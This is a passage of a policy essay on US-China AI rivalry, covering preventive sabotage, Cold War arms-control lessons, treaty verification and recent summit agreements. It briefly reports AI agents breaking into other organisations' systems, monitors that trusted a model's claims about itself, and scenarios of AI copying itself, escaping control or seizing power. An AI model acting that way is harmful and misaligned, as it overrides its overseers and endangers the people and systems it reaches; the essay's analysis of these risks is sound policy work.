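The case against each exception is weaker than it looks. A government might race because it wants superintelligence for itself, or because it has misread its rival. Delaney reports that influential people in China seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. China could therefore be building AI fast enough to alarm Washington without expecting anyone to gain a decisive advantage. A rival might see every American data centre and still not know how capable the AI inside was. It might also tolerate being behind if it expected to catch up soon.

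A country might also decide not to attack even though it knows what is at stake, sees the project and expects to lose the race. It might think that an attack would fail, or that the retaliation would be worse than losing.

### Why leaders might hold back

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by the RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash, examines which conditions would make leaders more or less likely to attack. Clark (2025) draws on this work in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter about AI research, to argue that war becomes more likely if leaders believe AI will become very powerful. He sees a dilemma for government advisers, because explaining how much AI could change the world might make an attack more likely, but withholding this from leaders is hard to defend. Leaders who also believed that the winner might lose control of its AI would at least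 have a reason to negotiate.

American leaders faced a milder version of this choice over China's first nuclear bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy had an envoy ask whether the Soviet Union would act with the United States against the Chinese programme, but the Soviets were not interested. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its bomb the next month. They held back even though China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States would have them if China attacked its data centres. But Johnson's advisers did not think the bomb would let China disarm the United States. A government that feared a rival could use superintelligence to disarm it would have a much stronger reason to act.

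Whether a government should attack depends partly on how likely the attack is to succeed. In the earlier illustration, the losing government suffered a harm of 100 from domination and 40 from attacking, and the attack was certain to succeed. If the attack has only an even chance of success, the government should attack only when its chance of losing is above 80 per cent, rather than 40. If the attack's chance of success is below 40 per cent, attacking is never worthwhile.

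Abecassis's doubts about sabotage therefore weaken Katzke and Futerman's argument as well as MAIM. But a delay could still be valuable in a close race. If China were seven months behind, sabotage that delayed American developers by six months would almost close the gap.

Katzke and Futerman are also right that a limited attack may look much less harmful to the attacker than a war. If a secret cyberattack harmed the attacker by only 10 points and had an even chance of working, the government that was behind should try it when its chance of losing rose above 20 per cent. A country that races for superintelligence should therefore expect a good deal of espionage and sabotage. Open war is less likely, though sabotage could lead to it if one side misjudged what the other would tolerate.

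### What survives of deterrence theory

Cold War strategists understood that a threat works only if the other side believes it will be safe if it complies. This applies even more to AI. If China threatened to sabotage an American project, the United States would need to believe that China would not use a halt to get ahead. Delaney thinks China would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown, which would make it easier for Washington to agree.

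Delaney suggests that the United States could make its promises about superintelligence easier to believe by training its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a replacement without that rule. He doubts that American leaders would accept such strict limits on themselves. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, nevertheless centres his alternative to MAIM on assurance, mutual restraint and resilience.

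Many Cold War strategists thought the balance was most stable when each side's weapons were safe and its cities were exposed, since vulnerable weapons gave the enemy a reason to attack early. MAIM leaves data centres exposed, as cities were, but they are also what a frightened rival would most want to destroy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead proposes deterring conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient to attack. A country cannot fully follow both plans, since that resilience would make sabotage less effective.

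Protecting nuclear forces has fewer drawbacks, and a government that trusts its missiles to survive an attack has less reason to launch one. Either government can start alone, and the benefit doesn't depend on agreeing on a line or detecting a secret project.

Secure missiles would not protect anyone from a superintelligence that escaped its makers' control. The threat of sabotage might reduce that danger if it persuaded developers to choose slower and safer methods, but it could also make them hurry. The Lowy Institute commentary warns that a state may launch an unfinished, unsafe system to stop its rival from deploying one first. A state that expected sabotage would have a similar reason to rush to finish before it happened.

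## Which lessons of arms control and crisis management still apply?

The superpowers also negotiated while they threatened each other. Some of their agreements limited weapons, and others only made misunderstandings less likely. Four Cold War episodes are relevant to AI: an American plan to put atomic energy under international control, American efforts to help other countries lock their nuclear weapons, the treaty against biological weapons, and the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The hotline and the locks required less of each side than the plan and the treaty did, and they are better models for AI.

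### The Baruch Plan and the fear of a frozen lead

In March 1946, a group of American officials and scientists proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make material for bombs. They doubted that inspectors alone could police nationally owned plants, because the same plant could serve peaceful or military purposes. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the idea to the United Nations that June, added that the authority should punish violators swiftly and that no country should be able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs and share its knowledge in stages, as the controls took effect.

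Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the reverse order. Every country would first renounce atomic weapons and destroy any it had within three months, and then they would discuss controls. On 1 July, when the talks had barely begun, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines why the plan failed. One reason was that Moscow saw it as a way to preserve the American lead. The United States would keep its bombs while foreigners inspected Soviet industry, and even after the final stage the Americans would know how to build a bomb and the Soviets would not. Soviet scientists started their first reactor on 25 December 1946. A few days later the UN commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet agreement it could not go ahead.

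A joint slowdown in AI could fail for the same reason. If both countries froze their AI at today's level, China would stay about seven months behind, on Epoch's estimate, and the United States would keep its advantage in chips. Chinese leaders could reasonably suspect that the freeze was meant to preserve the American lead. But if the agreement let China catch up, it might be worse for the United States than racing, as the earlier example showed.

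In one respect, AI is easier to control by agreement than the atomic bomb was. In 1946 the United States already had the bomb and would have had to give it up. Nobody is known to have superintelligence, so an agreement not to build it would leave neither side with a monopoly. Governments seem to find it easier to renounce weapons they do not yet have. In 1967, for example, the superpowers agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit before either had done so. The leader in AI would still be better placed if the agreement collapsed, but China would not have to live under an American superintelligence while it waited for the later stages.

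Stalin could also make his country safer by refusing the plan, because a Soviet bomb would deter an American nuclear attack. A Chinese superintelligence would not protect China if it escaped from the laboratory that built it. Chinese leaders who believe this could happen have a reason Stalin lacked to accept an imperfect agreement.

### Making a rival safer without making it stronger

Soon after the United States began fitting coded locks to its nuclear weapons, American officials wanted the Soviet Union to do the same, because a missile launched by a rogue Soviet officer would kill as many Americans as one launched on Moscow's orders. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described the locks in a public speech at the University of Michigan, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them. He did not explain the circuits, but a competent engineer who knew that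 such a lock was possible could design one.

Later requests were harder to meet. In the 1990s Chinese weapons scientists asked for American help with locks, and the Clinton administration refused. By then the best locks were built deep into the warhead, so explaining one could reveal how the warhead worked. After 2001 the United States spent heavily to help Pakistan guard its weapons, but Pakistani officials were wary of American locks. They feared the locks might contain a hidden switch that would let the United States disable the weapons.

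Jeffrey Ding argues in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) that how easily rivals can share safety technology depends largely on how complex it is. A country can share a general idea in a speech, but sharing a complicated system requires engineers from both countries to work together for a long time, because much of what they know is not in any manual. Governments allow such work only if they trust each other a good deal.

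Many lessons from this year's AI incidents are simple. A developer should check that a test environment is cut off from the internet, and should not rely on a monitor that accepts a model's statements about itself without checking them. OpenAI and Anthropic have published these findings, so any Chinese developer can read them. Following the advice would make a Chinese laboratory safer without making its models much more capable.

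Other safety methods are more like the locks inside the warhead. OpenAI used human feedback, a training technique that safety researchers had helped develop, to turn an awkward text generator into ChatGPT, a product that millions of people wanted. A method that made AI reliably obey its developers would also make it more useful to an army. This is less of a problem with nuclear locks, because they make a missile harder to fire without permission but don't improve its accuracy.

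In the earlier example, joint restraint slightly raised the chance of Chinese domination because a more careful China was more likely to keep control of its AI. Sharing the best safety methods would do the same. An American government that feared losing control of AI more than it feared China would accept that risk, since an AI that escaped in China could harm Americans too. A government with the opposite fears would share only advice on containment and testing.

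### The treaty that the Soviet Union broke

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, which he said had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". An infectious disease could spread back to the country that released it, and in this respect biological weapons were the Cold War weapons most like a misaligned AI.

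Nixon had other reasons that apply less well to AI. Biological weapons were cheap, and American research could have shown poorer countries how to make them. The United States also already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so it lost little by giving up biological ones. AI has no such substitute, and a country that gave up its most advanced systems would also lose whatever they could do for its economy, scientists and conventional forces.

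The United States destroyed its biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed a convention that banned developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. It did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

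The Soviet Union then enlarged its programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax from the plant in Sverdlovsk killed people in 1979, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and kept to that story for more than a decade. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

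Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind only after touring former American weapons sites in December 1991, more than 20 years after Nixon's announcement. The United States had stopped and said so publicly, but it had not convinced one of the people whose opinion mattered most.

The danger of an outbreak at home did not restrain the Soviet programme either. Its leaders thought they could manage the risk, and they had a rival to keep up with. A government might treat the danger of a runaway AI the same way.

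Soviet cheating on arms treaties did not give Moscow power over the United States, because American nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. Cheating on an AI treaty could harm the honest side much more if superintelligence gave its owner a decisive advantage. A cheater could also lose control of its system and ruin both countries. In the earlier example, an agreement was better than racing only if the chance of undetected Chinese cheating was below about 30 per cent, assuming that domination and loss of control were equally bad. After the Soviet experience, few Americans would trust a promise that much without verification, so an AI treaty would need a way to check compliance.

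### Could inspectors find a secret AI project?

The nuclear treaties of the 1970s limited objects that satellites could photograph, such as missile silos and submarines. An AI model is a file, and satellites can't see someone copy it. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive.

AI also has far more civilian uses than a missile. The same chips, and often the same model, can check a tax return or search for weaknesses in a power station's software. A strict limit on the most capable models would therefore restrict ordinary business, while an exemption for business would allow almost every use.

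Private ownership adds another difficulty. Cold War governments negotiated over arsenals they owned. An American president negotiating over AI would be making promises on behalf of companies with shareholders and trade secrets, and would have to persuade them to admit inspectors from a rival state. The Chinese government can put more pressure on its companies, but it is harder for outsiders to find out whether it has done so. According to War on the Rocks, a website about defence and foreign policy, governments are also reluctant to accept any limit because nobody knows how much military advantage AI will bring. Governments have also lost interest in older kinds of arms control. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

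Chips and electricity are easier to check than models. Developers train their most advanced models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that can use as much power as a city. ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the leading AI processors. Inspectors could record where each chip goes after it leaves the factory, much as nuclear inspectors track uranium.

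Inspectors would need to know what a country was doing with its chips as well as how many it had. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes one way to check. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. The developer would later declare the data and methods it had used, and inspectors would repeat short stretches of the training to see whether the snapshots matched. They would need to repeat only a sample. If a developer had used 5 per cent of its chip time for something undeclared, inspectors who picked 60 stretches at random would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that was falsely reported.

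That calculation covers only chips that the inspectors know about. Mauricio Baker and colleagues therefore propose several overlapping checks in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). The chips would have built-in security features, separate devices would monitor them from outside, and people would help, for example as whistleblowers. A cheater would have to defeat all of these at once. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually check large AI projects this way without exposing each other's secrets, but warn that engineers have yet to build or properly test much of the equipment.

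In 2025, researchers at MIRI, including David Abecassis, who doubted that sabotage would be enough, went further and drafted a treaty to prevent superintelligence. It would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Epoch estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, used about 20 times as many. The treaty would also require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. At typical efficiency, 16 of these chips would need about five years to reach the limit, so a small hidden cluster would not help a cheater much.

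A fixed limit on computing power would become less effective as training methods improved. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level had been halving about every eight months. After two years at that rate, a training run within the limit could produce a model that would once have needed eight times as much computing power. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research into better methods, as the MIRI draft proposes. Inspectors would find it much harder to check what a few researchers were thinking about than to check a data centre.

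The bottleneck in chips may not last either. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of the American chips they were still allowed to buy, because they were trying to build their own supply. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying they are "probably many years behind". If they catch up, a treaty would need inspectors inside Chinese chip factories as well as a record of TSMC's sales. American export controls slow China down, but they also encourage it to build a supply that would be harder for foreigners to count.

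A treaty banning superintelligence might eventually become possible, but the tools to verify compliance are not ready. Even when rivals cannot limit a weapon, they can still talk about it.

### Hotlines and incidents at sea

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Soviet and American leaders could take many hours to arrive. The following year the two governments set up a hotline, initially a pair of teleprinters. According to War on the Rocks, the United States used it to avoid miscalculation during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 the superpowers agreed to open permanent centres for exchanging notices about nuclear risks, and in 2013 Washington and Moscow extended the system to cyberattacks. President Barack Obama used it in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

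In the 1960s, American and Soviet naval ships and aircraft harassed each other at sea and sometimes collided. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required commanders to keep a safe distance and barred them from simulating attacks, for instance by pointing guns at the other side's ships. Officers from both navies then met regularly to review the incidents that still happened.

The hotline and the naval agreement were confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting either side's arsenal. Each side could benefit without trusting the other very much, because neither wanted an accidental war.

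Such measures are also easy to abandon. Russia stopped sharing information about its forces under one European arrangement in 2023. A hotline also works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country.

AI adds a reason to have a hotline but also makes a hotline less reliable. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, as OpenAI's agents got into other organisations' systems this year. He says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A call might at least give them time to investigate.

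But a Soviet or American leader knew whether he had ordered a missile launch, while a government may not know what a private company's agents are doing. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm eight days after the main break-in began, and Anthropic found its incidents only by reviewing old records. An official who picked up the telephone on the second day could have denied the break-in in good faith and been wrong. A government that had ordered a cyberattack could also blame a runaway agent, an excuse nobody could have offered for a missile launch.

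The channel will therefore depend on what each government knows about its own companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on, and would probably need technical staff to handle them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two countries to concentrate on incidents that cause major physical or economic damage, such as an AI accidentally hacking a hospital and forcing it to close. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thinks anything involving the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly.

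AI could also cause a crisis by giving leaders bad information. War on the Rocks claims that a false intelligence report written by AI nearly led to a war between the United States and China this spring, during American military operations against Iran. A hotline is well suited to this danger because each government would know whether it had done what the report described.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

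Chinese and American officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and both sides called them constructive (Xu and Yang, 2024, *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation*). That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement did not limit other military uses of AI or provide a way to check that either side complied.

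The official talks then stopped for about two years. Trump and Xi agreed to resume them during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, shortly before Xi came to Washington, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security.

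The two presidents approved the idea later that month. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for SI incidents. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the talks are not limited to superintelligence in the usual sense. China's version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), is almost identical but calls the technology AI, puts the next exchange in November, and adds that the two countries' armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Neither text defines an incident or identifies who would answer a call.

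On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that the presidents' next meeting, in the Chinese city of Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue and that the two sides expected to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. He also said that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

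Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told reporters safety measures, at least minimal ones, were a good thing. Asked what minimal would mean, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz. It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue that month or whether the presidents' conversation replaced it.

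Bessent gave the fullest account of the result in a television interview the next day. He said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Later he said that no "major military operation" should begin unless a human is involved. The second promise is much weaker. A drone that chose its own target would break the first, but the second might allow it if a general had approved the operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained which it meant or how anyone would monitor compliance. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement.

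The same day, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He had long argued that regulation would help China, and he did not say what the guardrails would be or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

A War on the Rocks article published before the Shenzhen meeting described the September agreement as confidence-building, not arms control. The agreement would not slow either country's research or change the balance of power between them, and it had no means of verification or enforcement. The November announcements have not changed that. Human control of military operations would be a real limit if the two governments wrote it down and found a way to check it, but they have done neither. Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

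### Would China use the talks to catch up?

Supporters of the talks say the talks address dangers the two countries share even if they never trust each other. A paper from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that either side could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation when mistrust is already deep. It also argues that neither country gains if AI lets small groups make biological weapons. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, thinks practical cooperation should continue alongside competition. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), she finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went so long without official talks.

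Talks could also help each government judge whether the other believes in the danger, which satellites cannot show. Joint restraint is hard to reach if each suspects that the other does not. Officials who compare incidents and test results over several years could still be misled about their counterparts' concern, but they would have more evidence than speeches provide. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that simply starting this conversation was the most realistic goal.

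Sceptics fear that China would use the talks to gain time or knowledge. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said China was close enough to the United States to believe it could catch up, which complicates any cooperation. China might ask detailed questions about American testing and reveal little in return. It might encourage the United States to slow down while its own laboratories carried on, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. Or it might demand better chips as a condition of continuing to talk. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar, said of this year's summits in general that China's goal had been to "keep dragging things out and keep talking", according to Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*.

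Some evidence suggests that the two sides want different things. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that Beijing seemed to see the earlier AI talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, like talks on climate change, while the Americans treated them as a specialised way to manage risks. If the Chinese government values the meetings for their own sake, it has less reason to make sure they produce results.

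The talks have not yet led the United States to ease its chip restrictions on China. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. China objected and threatened countermeasures, but the meeting went ahead. The United States has not promised to slow down its AI development either, so China has no such promise to exploit.

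Chinese sceptics could make the opposite complaint. The United States is restricting China's chips while offering to discuss the dangers of advanced AI, and its officials say openly that they mean to stay ahead. Someone in Beijing who remembered the Baruch Plan might conclude that Washington wanted to settle the rules while it was still in the lead. Chan suggests that Trump's confidence in the American lead is part of why he is willing to talk.

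McGuire himself does not oppose the dialogue. He thinks it can help both governments understand the risks and build confidence, though September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. An incident channel gives a rival little to steal, provided that each warning describes what happened without explaining how the model works. An exchange on testing needs more care, because some results would reveal how capable a secret model is. The sceptics' objection would be far stronger against a joint slowdown, which would require inspections that neither government mentioned in its September text.

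## Was the rival really racing, then and now?

Most arguments for racing assume that the rival is racing too. In the nuclear age, American scientists and officials twice hurried to build weapons because they believed a hostile dictatorship was getting ahead of them, and both times they were wrong. They made the opposite mistake with the first Soviet atomic bomb, which came years earlier than they expected.

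### The German bomb

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium atoms in Berlin. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, feared that Germany would turn the discovery into a bomb. He helped draft a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed on 2 August 1939. It warned that a single bomb might destroy a whole port. Its evidence about Germany was that the Germans had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines they had seized, and that the son of a senior German diplomat worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American uranium experiments.

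The evidence was thin, but the fear of a German bomb was reasonable. Germany had some of the world's best physicists, and in 1940 it captured the Norwegian plant that produced most of the world's heavy water, which is useful in reactors. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941.

Germany considered a full atomic bomb programme and decided against it in 1942. That June, Albert Speer, the armaments minister, met Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist on the German project. Speer concluded that a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and that Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. He later recalled that Heisenberg could not promise that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that this displeased Hitler. German physicists continued a small reactor project but never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States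 spent almost all of the Manhattan Project's roughly $2 billion after Germany had given up on building a bomb.

The Allies did not know this. By early 1944 British intelligence doubted that there was a large German programme, but the Americans wanted proof. They got it late that year, when a team of scientists and soldiers followed the Allied armies into Strasbourg and found the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the diplomat's son from Einstein's letter. The papers showed that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Samuel Goudsmit, the team's chief scientist, told an army officer that the United States would now not have to use its own bomb. The officer replied that if the United States had such a weapon, it would use it.

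By then the project had other reasons to continue. The United States was still fighting Japan, the project's factories were close to producing enough material for a bomb, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Los Alamos laboratory when he learned that there was no German bomb, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered ten weeks before the first test. Einstein later called signing the letter a great mistake, though he thought the danger from Germany partly excused it.

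### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested a missile able to reach the United States, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In November the Gaither Report, by a committee of outside experts, warned President Eisenhower that the Soviet Union might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, recalled secret forecasts in 1958 that the Soviet Union would have several hundred long-range missiles, perhaps by 1959 and almost certainly by 1960 or 1961.

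These forecasts rested mainly on how many missiles Soviet factories could build if they tried. American spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so the lack of missiles in their pictures proved little. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories made missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, gave the highest estimates of the Soviet force. Eisenhower doubted that there was a missile gap but did not want to reveal the spy flights. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

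The first successful American spy satellite returned its film in August 1960. By September 1961, intelligence agencies had cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Ellsberg recalled that the satellites had found four missiles, all at one site, when the United States had about 40. By that count, the forecasts he had worked from were more than 50 times too high.

After the discovery, Ellsberg thought he had misjudged both what the Soviet leaders could do and what they wanted. Those few years were their only chance to disarm the United States with a surprise missile attack, and they had not built the force to do it.

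The American build-up went on anyway. Kennedy's government had already ordered more missiles, and the Air Force wanted thousands. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles, reportedly because he thought Congress would not accept fewer. In October 1961 his deputy announced that the United States was far ahead. A year later Khrushchev tried to put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for his shortage of long-range ones. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States, so the race Americans had imagined in 1958 had become real.

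### The Soviet bomb that came early

A government that always assumed its rivals were bluffing would also have been wrong. A CIA memorandum dated 20 September 1949 still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic test, which had taken place three weeks earlier. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had expected the Soviet Union to need up to 20 years, partly because he thought it had little good uranium. The scientists Vannevar Bush and James Conant had told the government in 1944 that a rival might catch up in three or four years, which was close to the truth.

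This error also sped up the race. The shock of the Soviet test helped persuade President Truman to order work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950. Officials built more weapons to catch up when they overestimated a rival, and also when they discovered they had underestimated one. Better information might have slowed them in both cases.

### Who says that China is racing?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at the University of Cambridge, thinks Americans are repeating the missile-gap mistake. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a longer passage, which begins with the point that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. He thinks the real race,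 to artificial general intelligence (AGI), is mainly between American companies.

In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh, the journalist Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim circulated *When the Chips Are Down*, a study of how the technology industry has used the story. Liu's article in Transformer, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, gives many of the examples. In 2017 Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later decided it was a sales pitch. In 2024 opponents of a Californian bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would let China take the lead. OpenAI's proposals for the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and used competition with China to support every request.

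The practice has continued. Capelouto (2026), in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, cites a WIRED report that a group backed by technology figures paid influencers to present China as a technological threat. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, makes the related complaint that companies and politicians use the race to argue against safety rules.

The people who benefit from this story could still be right. The Air Force had an interest in exaggerating the number of Soviet missiles, but it took satellites to show that the number was wrong. Szilard was wrong about Germany even though he had no contracts to win. Finding out whether China is racing therefore requires evidence about China itself.

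### What China has said and done

China's government has wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030 since it published a national plan in 2017, but that does not mean it is trying to build superintelligence first. Its main current programme, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through industry and public services and, according to Transformer, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The government has also made no concerted effort to bring the country's computing power under central control, which it would probably do if it were running a state project to build AGI.

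Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, reported in The Wire China in 2025 that they saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project and that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent. By contrast, Rendall and colleagues report that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called in 2024 for an American programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

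AI has advanced a lot since 2025, and Chinese leaders may have changed their minds. China's five-year plan, released in March 2026, promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer considers this wording cautious, and the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI. But the goal now appears in the country's most important planning document.

Chinese companies are bolder. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, called AGI only a starting point and superintelligence the ultimate goal. DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable models surprised Americans in early 2025, also says it is pursuing AGI. But Chinese companies have much less to spend than their American rivals. Alibaba planned to invest just over $50 billion in AI and computing over three years, while Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in a single year.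 Chan told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers and the industry as a whole were running several AI races, including one to make models more efficient.

A sceptic could reply that China spends less because American export controls leave it short of chips, and that it would race if it could. This is a good objection, and nobody outside the Chinese leadership can rule it out. Germany gave up on building a bomb partly because it lacked the resources, and it might have gone ahead with more. But it was short of them, and it did stop. If a chip shortage is holding China back, its aims could change quickly once it makes enough of its own.

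Strong Chinese models are weaker evidence than they seem that China is racing to reach superintelligence first. Abiri writes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months, and Epoch estimates a seven-month lag, which also suggests a close contest. But a country that only wanted good AI for its factories and hospitals would build strong models too. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China has a crash programme to reach superintelligence first. If strong Chinese models were 90 per cent likely with such a programme and 70 per cent likely without one, seeing them should raise that estimate only to about 24 per cent.

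Secrecy and state control would be better evidence of whether China is racing. Rendall and colleagues argue that AI does not yet show the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and Chinese companies have published many of their best models for anyone to download. But China has told leading AI researchers and executives to avoid travelling to the United States. In April 2026 it also blocked the sale of Manus, a Chinese-founded AI company, to Meta, which Zhang (2026) treats as part of a contest for control of the next generation of AI. Both steps could be ordinary protection of a valuable industry, and the United States restricts its own technology for similar reasons. Even so, they make China's openness weaker evidence against a race than it was a year or two ago.

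Public evidence shows most clearly that the Chinese government wants to be a leader in AI. It also suggests, with less certainty, that some Chinese companies want to build superintelligence. There is little sign that the state has made it a national goal to build superintelligence first and dominate the world, but American policy often treats the evidence for the first two claims as proof of this one.

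Whether China is racing affects the choice between racing and restraint. In the earlier worked example, a unilateral slowdown was a much better policy if it cut the United States' chance of being first to 70 per cent rather than 50. If China were not racing, it would be less likely to use an American pause to get ahead, though it could still overtake the United States unintentionally by continuing to improve its commercial models.

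### What Chinese officials say about losing control

Chinese officials have discussed the danger that AI could escape human control. In September 2024 a national standards committee warned in a safety framework that future AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that reckless competition between countries over AI would become a "grey rhino", a Chinese policy term for an obvious danger that people ignore. Xi Jinping also called in Shenzhen for AI to be kept under human control.

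Other official statements are harder to interpret. In 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented an AI governance action plan that called for the technology to be safe, reliable and controllable, according to The Wire China. "Controllable" is common in Chinese technology policy, and it can also mean that China does not depend on foreign suppliers or that the Communist Party can control a system's output. An official who uses the word is not necessarily worried about a runaway superintelligence.

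China has also created some institutions. A 2024 Communist Party resolution proposed a system for overseeing AI security, and in February 2025 Chinese AI scientists and policy experts launched a counterpart to the institutes that other governments use to test AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke see a strong appetite for cooperation. Such statements aren't proof, since the Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons and then expanded its programme. The 2024 framework is somewhat better evidence than a speech at Davos because it also guides Chinese developers.

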